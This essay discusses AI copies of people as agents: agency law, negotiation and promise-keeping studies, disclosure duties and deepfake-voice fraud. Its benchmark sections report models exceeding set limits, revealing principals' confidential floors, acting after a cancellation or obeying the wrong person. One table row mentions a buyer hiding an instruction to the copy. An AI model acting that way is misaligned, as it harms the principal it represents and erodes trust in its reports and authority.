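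A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She must know the important facts and accept the whole deal. She can do this without saying so, for instance by keeping the payment. The deal then binds her as if she had authorised it from the start.

An agent's actual authority normally ends when the principal dies. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* quotes the reasoning from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. A principal's right of control assumes that she can assess the agent's work, give instructions and revoke the authority, and a dead person can do none of these. After Henry's death, his copy therefore couldn't sell his car, even if it could predict what price he would have taken. His executor could sell it, but an executor's power comes from the will and the court, so a copy that helped with the sale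 would be acting for the executor.

### How far this law covers software

A human agent agrees to act under the principal's control, but software doesn't agree to anything, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out. Under the Restatement, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes as the apparent consensus. Some scholars would still treat programs as "constructive agents", while others think this would complicate the law for no benefit. The article suggests a compromise in which the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. The published version, Kolt (2026), warns that the usual ways of controlling agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may work badly on software that makes very fast decisions for reasons nobody can interpret.

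Deployers can be bound by their copies' promises even though a copy isn't a legal agent. *Delegating to Machines*, a set of legal slides, notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, recognises contracts made by software even when no human knows about them. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce*, the airline tried to distance itself from the chatbot, but the tribunal treated it as a tool, "an interactive component" of the airline's website.

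A deployer may do better if courts treat a copy as an agent rather than only a tool. If it is a tool, any acceptance it sends is the deployer's own message, whatever limits she set in private. If it is an agent, the other side has to show that it had actual authority or that they reasonably believed it did. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* argues that courts need only decide when a person's earlier delegation and the software's later actions together amount to her agreement, and can avoid the general question of whether an AI can form a contract.

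Agency law also assumes that the agent works for a known principal. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that other parties also influence AI agents and that the law lacks adequate tools to deal with them. For example, a marketplace that supplies sellers with copies and earns a fee on each sale might prefer a quick sale to a good price.

### A $900 floor and an $850 sale

Rosa advertises a piano for $1,100. She writes in the listing, "my AI assistant can agree a price with you", and privately tells the copy never to go below $900. The copy accepts $850 from Daniel, who then hires a van and gives away his old piano.

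Rosa's instruction was clear, so the copy had no actual authority, express or implied, to accept $850. (If she had asked for "around $900", Daniel could argue that $850 was close enough.) But she told buyers that the copy could agree a price, and Daniel had no way of knowing about the floor. An offer of $850 for a $1,100 piano is also ordinary haggling. Rosa is probably bound, by apparent authority if the court treats the copy as an agent, or by her own message if it treats the copy as a tool.

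Small changes to the facts could change the answer.

| Change to the facts | Must Rosa probably sell at $850? |
|---|---|
| The listing says "I confirm every price myself" | No, because Daniel should have waited for her |
| Daniel knew about the $900 floor | No, because he couldn't reasonably rely on the acceptance |
| Daniel hid an instruction to the copy in his message | No, for the same reason |
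| The copy accepted $8.50 | No, because the mistake is obvious |
| The listing says she confirms prices, but she sees the deal and keeps his $850 | Yes, because she has ratified it |

If Rosa refuses to deliver, Daniel can typically claim the extra cost of a similar piano. If that piano costs $950, he could claim $100 and perhaps the cost of the van. If she delivers, she gets $50 less than her minimum. She could recover that from a human agent who had ignored her instructions, but a copy has no money, and the vendor's terms may exclude liability for the loss.

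FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* cautions that an authenticated transaction isn't necessarily an authorised one. Daniel can prove that the acceptance came from Rosa's account. That supports his belief that the copy could agree a price, but it doesn't show that Rosa had allowed this price. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, which discusses a chatbot that issued an invalid discount code, emphasises what the business led customers to believe. An instruction in the copy's prompt doesn't change what a buyer believes, so Rosa would be better protected by a sentence in the listing and ordinary software that blocks any acceptance below $900.

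### Keeping to a limit and keeping it secret

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested how well AI agents follow such instructions. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, runs 252 situations, such as refunds, medical bills and private sales, against each of seven bargaining tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. Each agent had two thresholds. In Rosa's case, these might let the agent accept $1,000 or more on its own, but require it to ask her about any offer of at least $900 but under $1,000 and refuse anything lower. An agent succeeded if it reached the right outcome without breaking a limit, skipping a required approval or revealing confidential information.

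A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92% of the test scenarios, while seventeen language models succeeded in between 6% and 75%. The models reached 13,755 agreements, 48% of which involved at least one breach of duty. Even the best model breached a duty in 18% of its agreements. A deal is therefore weak evidence that the agent represented its principal faithfully.

Selling below the floor, as Rosa's copy did, was one of the less common failures. Models agreed to terms worse than the limit in 1% to 26% of scenarios, but they revealed the limit to the other side in 2% to 80%. In one case, a company offered a $140 credit on an internet bill. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain if she got less than $145, and the company gave her $145. When Liu made the rule-based program reveal its limit in a single sentence, its average share of the available gain fell from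 70% to nothing. If Daniel would have paid $1,000, a copy that tells him "Rosa can't go below $900" has cost her $100, even though it never went below her floor.

In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after that met the old limit but not the new one. A software check on one model's binding actions removed nearly all of its unauthorised agreements, but the model kept revealing secrets because the check didn't read its messages.

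These agents represented their principals without imitating them. They were open models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current models may do much better. The scripted opponents were tougher than most real ones and exploited every limit the agents disclosed.

Negotiation gets harder when software is on both sides, for example if a recruiter's agent interviewed an applicant's copy. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models divide resources in 720 games. Each model could find the best division alone when given full information, but in 15.7% of rounds the pair claimed more than existed and both got nothing. One cause was that the models lost track of their agreements.

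### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

Rosa could avoid some of these problems if the copy only advised her and she accepted offers herself. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of optional AI help. Its 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, playing one game with each form. An adviser suggested a move that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move.

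When asked which they would use again, 44% of players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach, and the rest none. But only access to the delegate seemed to help the groups. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the maximum possible gain. Access to the delegate added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the adviser and 2.6 for the coach. The delegate's effect was statistically significant before correcting for the testing of three kinds of help (p = 0.033), but not after (p = 0.10).

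Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". All three kinds of help used the same model, but players with an adviser or coach changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious, even-looking trades. This can only be part of the explanation, because accepted offers made with AI help were worth nearly as much in adviser games (3.20 on average) as in delegate games (3.29), and there were about as many of them. The gap was bigger for offers that people made unaided, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The adviser also took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving players less time to think.

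The game gave each player's chips a fixed value, so the delegate knew exactly what its player wanted. A copy has to infer this, and an owner who overrides it may be correcting a mistake about her wishes. The experiment supports delegating when someone can state her goal as a number, as Rosa can. It offers less support when the copy must guess how much Maya values a free weekend. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest letting the delegate act but giving its owner a short time to veto. In a sale, this works only if the buyer knows the deal isn't final yet.

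### What the copy may disclose

A copy that answers for Maya must also decide which facts about her and her friends to share. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, studied which details people consider acceptable to share. They showed 169 people scenarios in which someone shares private information. Each message had nine versions, ranging from general to very detailed and from anonymous to fully identifiable. One version said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine, while another named Emily and the place where she attended a support meeting. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person described, and in half of the conditions an AI agent sent the message automatically.

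Using an agent made people more sensitive to names and other identifying details, but not less willing overall to accept disclosure. In an exploratory analysis, recipients' acceptance of fully identifiable messages was lower when an agent sent them, by 13 to 15 percentage points for messages about a third person and 28 to 30 points for messages about the sender. Recipients were more willing to accept detailed messages about a third person from an agent if the messages were anonymous.

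Maya could therefore reasonably set separate rules for names and details. She can't leave those rules to a vendor's idea of the average person, because people disagree too much. Two participants judging the same scenario in the same role agreed on only 59% of the messages, compared with about 50% by chance. The same participant's judgments also varied from one scenario to another. The scenarios were hypothetical and the agents weren't described as copies, so the results are useful for deciding what to ask Maya, but not for predicting her answers.

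### Who may cancel a promise

Suppose Maya's copy promises a client a draft by Tuesday, and a colleague then tells it not to bother. Wei, Shen and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (October 2026). In 1,440 simulated workplace chats, an assistant promised to do something for someone once a condition was met. For example, it might promise Alice that it would book a room once the agenda was final. Someone then cancelled the request. Wei and colleagues hold that only Alice, a person she names or someone authorised by the organisation's policy can release the assistant from its promise. A manager can't do so merely because he outranks her.

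Some of the six models kept promises that Alice had cancelled, and others dropped promises that only a colleague had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, still acted in 69% of runs after Alice directly told it not to, often after acknowledging her message. Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a colleague of equal rank cancelled it, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models went ahead in at least two thirds of runs.

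The mistakes had different remedies. A paragraph explaining who could cancel largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person, but it didn't stop the smaller ones from forgetting a valid cancellation. Most models forgot less when they kept a ledger of each promise and its current status. But the ledger alone made them worse at ignoring the wrong people, because they wrote down whatever the last speaker had said. With both remedies, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of the test cases correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

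When Maya's copy makes a promise, the promise is hers. If she tells the copy to drop the Tuesday draft, it should stop work, since she controls what it does for her. But she still owes the client the draft until the client releases her from the promise. The copy should therefore tell the client at once, ask for a new date, and record Maya's instruction in its ledger separately from the client's answer.

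### Whether a copy may change its mind

People often change their minds in a discussion, but someone who sends a copy isn't there to do so. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which 746 Americans helped divide budgets between AI safety priorities. Each person took part in three processes. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

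Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single system. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, although one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion and 13.9 when an agent went instead. Some of this change may be ordinary inconsistency, but an agent that sticks rigidly to the interview may argue for a budget its owner no longer wants.

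An agent that is allowed to change position may give way for reasons that wouldn't move its owner. In an earlier test with simulated people, agents that drafted policy statements together reached agreement at the first opportunity in every discussion, so the researchers switched to budgets to force some real disagreement. Across 5,947 simulated budget discussions, agents told to cooperate less or write longer messages had more influence on the result. An owner who learns this has a reason to tell her agent never to compromise, but if every owner did so, there would be little point in having the agents meet.

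Political theorists have long disagreed about the same choice for human representatives. Some think a representative is a delegate who should follow the voters' instructions. Others agree with Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his own judgment, even when they disagree with it. Instructions keep power with the voters, but nobody can write instructions for every proposal that might come up. A representative who uses his own judgment can respond to new arguments, and voters who dislike the result can replace him.

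Burke's view is harder to apply to a copy, because "its own judgment" could mean two things. If the copy decides what seems best to the underlying model, it has stopped representing Maya. If it decides as she would, it is predicting her decision, and it is still doubtful that copies can judge as their originals would. Following instructions is therefore the safer default whenever the copy votes, signs or spends money. Using judgment is more acceptable when Maya can easily reverse the result, as when the copy suggests a compromise that she will read before anyone adopts it.

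A copy can respond to a good argument without changing its owner's vote. Suppose Maya opposed a new office because of the rent, and someone shows that the landlord has halved it. Her copy can tell the meeting that this answers the only objection she gave, and ask for time to consult her. If the decision can't wait, the minutes should record her original vote and the new rent, so that later readers can see she voted without knowing about the reduction.

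## What the other party must be told

A copy with narrow powers can still mislead people who don't know what those powers are. Suppose Omar, an analyst, asks his manager Helen about a proposal and gets this reply from her account: "Looks good. Book the supplier for Monday. Helen (AI-generated)". Omar learns from the label that the reply was AI-generated, which is one of four facts he may need.

| What Omar may need to know | Does the label tell him? | What he may wrongly assume without it |
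|---|---|---|
| Whether an AI wrote the message | Yes | Helen has read his proposal |
| Whom the AI imitates | No | The reply predicts what Helen would think |
| Whether that person approved the copy | No | Helen knows that the copy exists |
| Whether the message binds anyone | No | The department will pay the supplier |

None of these facts follows from the others. A general assistant with access to Helen's mailbox could have written the reply without imitating her. If a copy of Helen wrote the reply, her department might have built that copy from her old messages while she was on leave. If she set the copy up herself, she may have meant it only to comment on proposals.

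A better label would read: "This is an AI copy of Helen. She set it up but hasn't read this message. It can comment on proposals but can't approve spending." The last sentence protects Helen as well as Omar, because apparent authority depends on what she has led people to believe. She could also tell her team most of this in advance and keep the label on each message short, but that wouldn't help a supplier or a new colleague who never saw the announcement.

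### The argument for disclosure

The case for telling Omar can be set out in five steps:

1. People rely on a message partly because of who they think is behind it.
2. A message from a copy suggests that the original is behind it, and recipients often can't tell that she isn't.
3. Without being told, they may therefore rely on attention, judgment or a promise that the original never gave.
4. It is wrong to let someone rely on a false impression that you created and could easily correct, unless you have a strong reason.
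5. The deployer should therefore correct the impression before the recipient relies on it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which doesn't hold for every message. If Omar asks where to find the expenses form and gets the right link, he hasn't relied on Helen's judgment, but if he asks whether to report a colleague, he has relied on it heavily. The argument therefore requires more disclosure the more it matters that the real person considered the question.

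A manager's approval is evidence that she has looked at the proposal and will defend it later. The same sentence from her copy doesn't provide that evidence, so a label gives Omar useful information. One could still object to the first step that good advice is good whoever wrote it, so a label only triggers prejudice. This objection has some force for advice Omar can check.

### The chief executive and the Wade Bot

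Zapier, an American software company, let researchers test the first two steps on its staff. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand, 2024) reports how employees judged answers from their chief executive, Wade Foster, and from a bot trained on his earlier communications. According to Harvard Business Review's *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages* (2025), the researchers collected questions from 105 employees, and Foster and the "Wade Bot" each answered them.

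Employees correctly identified the bot's answers 59% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Those who had worked there for at least three years were right 62% of the time, compared with 58% for newer staff. Given the size of the group, a gap that small is weak evidence that familiarity helps.

When employees believed that an answer came from AI, they rated it as less helpful, even if Foster had written it. The belief may have lowered the rating, or employees may have assumed that vague, unhelpful answers came from the bot. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 218 Americans who didn't know the speakers, using chief executives' real answers from earnings calls and AI imitations of them. Answers labelled as AI got lower ratings whether an executive or the AI had produced them, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

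Foster told Harvard Business Review that he never read one of the bot's answers and thought it wasn't him, but that he sometimes thought, "I kind of disagree." His staff might have missed those disagreements, because the bot imitated his manner even when it didn't give his opinion. He was considering letting employees consult the bot, with disclaimers so that they wouldn't treat its answers as his directives, which the label "AI-generated" doesn't make clear.

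### What honesty costs

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 later experiments in which people who disclosed their use of AI were consistently trusted less than people who didn't. In one, students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading. Softer wording of the disclosure didn't remove the effect. But people were trusted even less when someone else revealed their use of AI.

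The loss seems largest when a message is supposed to show personal effort. Cardon and Coman, in *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), asked about 1,100 professionals to judge a message of congratulations. When a supervisor had used little AI, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40 to 52% when the supervisor had relied on it heavily.

Neither study tested a copy of a particular person. A copy might do better than a generic tool because it draws on the supervisor's own views, or worse because it gives a false impression of closeness.

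These results give deployers a reason to stay silent, but silence becomes riskier with every message. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Helen's team would trust her 10 points less if she admitted to using a copy and 30 points less if they found out themselves. Hiding the copy then loses her less trust on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. If each message has a 5% chance of giving the copy away, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 messages will. The risk doesn't build up this way for a swindler who needs only one successful call.

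### Three hard cases

Suppose Helen's copy drafts a reply to Omar, and she reads it, changes a figure and sends it. Under this argument she doesn't need to label the reply, because the judgment Omar relies on is hers. Foster follows roughly this rule. His staff know that he uses AI to write, he doesn't mention it each time, and he accepts that he must stand by everything he sends. If Helen approves drafts without reading them, recipients are again left with the false impression that the judgment is hers. A letter of condolence that she carefully approves also creates a false impression if the recipient values it because she thinks Helen struggled to find the words.

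When an AI copy speaks for someone, listeners need to know that the voice is synthetic, even if the person approved every sentence. *AI CEO Clones Are Here* (House, 2026) reports that Sam Sidhu, chief executive of Customers Bank, used an AI version of himself to deliver prepared remarks on an earnings call. Investors who hear such remarks may correctly attribute the words to the chief executive, but some also listen for hesitation or confidence, and a clone's tone is not evidence of either.

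In July 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress whose illness had taken her ability to speak clearly, addressed the House of Representatives through a clone of her earlier voice. She chose the words, so her listeners were relying on her own judgment. The label "AI-generated" would have been misleading because it suggests that a machine wrote the speech. She could accurately say "I'm using a synthetic version of my own voice", and she might want to explain why, but the argument for disclosure gives strangers no general right to her medical history. If the software also began to write her replies, she would owe listeners the same information as anyone else who lets a copy answer.

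A mourner asks a copy of his father to stay in character and never mention that it is an AI. He already knows it is one, so the copy doesn't deceive him by speaking as his father, any more than an actor would. But weeks later he types, "Is it really you?" The copy can't reliably tell whether he is still playing along or has started to believe it. A permanent notice outside the conversation would let the copy stay in character without leaving him in doubt. If he seems to be asking sincerely, the service should answer outside the character. His agreement also doesn't cover anyone else who talks to the copy, such as a daughter who picks up the phone.

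Sometimes people have good reason to hide who is behind a message. *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called SecondVoice, in which a virtual character named Bob sits at the table and raises points that someone in the group has privately chosen, without naming that person. Half of the 16 participants used Bob for a point they didn't make aloud, compared with 18.8% who did so with an anonymous text board. Everyone could see that Bob was a proxy, so hiding the author created no false belief about who had spoken. If Bob had looked and sounded like someone in the group, the others would have attributed his points to that person.

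### The European rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also mark synthetic text, sound and images in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks. This grace period did not apply to the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

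The most useful guidance on copies is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind the courts. Under the guidelines, an agent that manages correspondence or negotiates contracts should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. This tells people more than an "AI-generated" label does, but the person an agent acts for isn't always the person it imitates. If Jonas's former employer uses a copy of him to answer customers, the copy acts for the company but imitates Jonas. A label that identified the copy only as an AI acting for the company would meet the guidelines but leave customers wondering why it writes like Jonas, whom they used to deal with.

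Under the guidelines, a clause in the terms and conditions isn't enough disclosure on its own, nor is a hidden watermark or the word "assistant". The provider must have the system disclose what it is whenever someone asks, and companions that encourage emotional attachment will probably need to repeat the notice. The service must therefore answer the mourner's question even though he asked it to stay in character.

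Providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with AI when this is already obvious. The guidelines give the example of an internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI. A company might claim this exception for Helen's copy, but the guidelines limit it to cases that leave almost no doubt, and they count a human profile picture as a reason for doubt. A reply from Helen's own account, under her photograph, would be unlikely to qualify.

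A message that a person has properly reviewed and sent needs no notice, which fits the first of the three hard cases. It doesn't count as review if someone merely could have stepped in. The guidelines also require machine-readable marking for realistic speech in a specific person's voice, except when people with disabilities use customised voices to express their own words.

Deployers have separate duties when a copy has a face or a voice. They must visibly or audibly label a deepfake, which the Act defines as generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission counts a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees as a deepfake, even if no one meant to deceive them. Deployers don't have to label internal company text, because their duty to label text covers only what they publish to inform the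 public about matters of public interest. If Helen's copy addressed her team on video, the deployer would therefore have to label it as a deepfake. In a chat, the provider is responsible for identifying the AI.

People who use a copy for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, though its provider still does. For example, a mourner who makes a private video of his father for relatives needn't label it, but the company that sells the software must still mark the output. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

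Article 50 does not require a copy to disclose whether the person it imitates agreed to it. Labelling an unauthorised copy doesn't make it lawful, since data-protection law and rights in a person's image or voice still apply. Contract law determines whether the copy's words bind anyone.

### American rules on bots and calls

American states mostly regulate particular uses. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure avoids liability. Maine passed a broader consumer rule in 2025, under which a business must give notice if its chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI with consumers must say so if a consumer clearly asks, and members of licensed professions must disclose it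 without being asked in some high-risk conversations.

None of these laws is aimed at Omar, who is neither a consumer nor a voter when he writes to his manager. The mourner has better protection in some states. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. A griefbot that keeps up an emotional relationship with its user would probably count as a companion.

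In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law that restricts automated calls. Callers generally need the recipient's consent before using an AI-generated voice, and the message must identify who is responsible for the call. The ruling didn't require callers to say that the voice was AI-generated, so a recipient could learn which company was calling and still think a real employee was speaking.

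### What AI developers allow

The company that supplies the model also limits a deployer's choices. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets businesses give the model another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. An employee who sincerely asks Allaire's copy at Circle whether she has reached Allaire should therefore get a truthful answer. Role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying, so the mourner can have his conversation in character. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy also forbids customers from using Claude's output to convince people that they are communicating with a human.

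OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, if the person has not consented and the use could confuse people about what is authentic. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, also says that by default they should not mislead users.

These rules cover what a company wants from its models and customers, but models don't always comply. Shi and colleagues' copies, for example, stayed in character even when judges asked outright. Someone who runs an open model on his own computer can also train it to insist that it is human, and no supplier can close his account.

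### When the caller will not disclose

In February 2025 several wealthy Italians received calls from someone whose voice sounded like that of Guido Crosetto, the country's defence minister. The caller asked for money to free kidnapped journalists and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Police later traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it.

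A disclosure rule would not have warned Moratti, because a swindler willing to commit fraud won't add a label. Such a rule does give authorities another offence to charge if they catch the callers. But if labels become common, they may even help swindlers, because people used to hearing "this is an AI voice" may take an unlabelled voice for a real one. The listening tests showed that people are poor at hearing the difference. It is safer to treat a familiar voice as no evidence of identity whenever money, passwords or confidential documents are at stake.

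The simplest check is to hang up and call back. It works because the person checking chooses the connection. Moratti could have looked up the number of the ministry's switchboard and rung it. Calling a number supplied by the caller would have led back to the swindlers, and the number on the screen proves little because callers can falsify it. A call-back fails if the criminals also control the real person's phone, so for large payments a company should require a second employee's approval through a separate system.

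A question about shared knowledge can expose an impersonator during a call. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received a call about a confidential acquisition from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. An outsider with a few public recordings of Vigna couldn't have known the answer.

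A copy built from someone's private messages is a more dangerous impostor because it can answer some personal questions. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, a copy with access to his mailbox could have found the title in seconds. Families and colleagues should therefore agree on a phrase in person and keep it out of messages, documents and recorded meetings. Anyone who receives a suspicious call should ask for the phrase and never supply it. Once used, the phrase should be replaced, since someone may have been listening.

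Signed credentials can prove much more, but they must be set up in advance. Helen holds a private key, a secret number that her software uses to sign a message. Anyone with her matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone changes even one word of the message. To authorise a copy, she signs a short credential stating that the copy is an AI imitating her, what it may agree to, and when its authority ends. The credential also contains the copy's own public key.

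When the copy writes to Omar, it attaches the credential and signs the message with its own key. Omar's software first checks that Helen signed the credential, then that the message came from the copy named in it. In a live call, his software can send a new random number for the copy to sign, so that an impostor can't reuse an old signature. The European Commission suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets in a similar way, to store attestations of an agent's identity and authority.

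Such a credential would give Omar all four facts in a form he can verify. It wouldn't show that Helen had read the message or that its advice was good, and anyone who stole her key could authorise a false copy. Omar also needs to get her public key from a source he trusts, such as the company's directory, because a swindler could make a key and put her name on it. The system protects the company's money only if Omar refuses to pay when the credential is missing, even if the caller has Helen's voice and says the payment is urgent.
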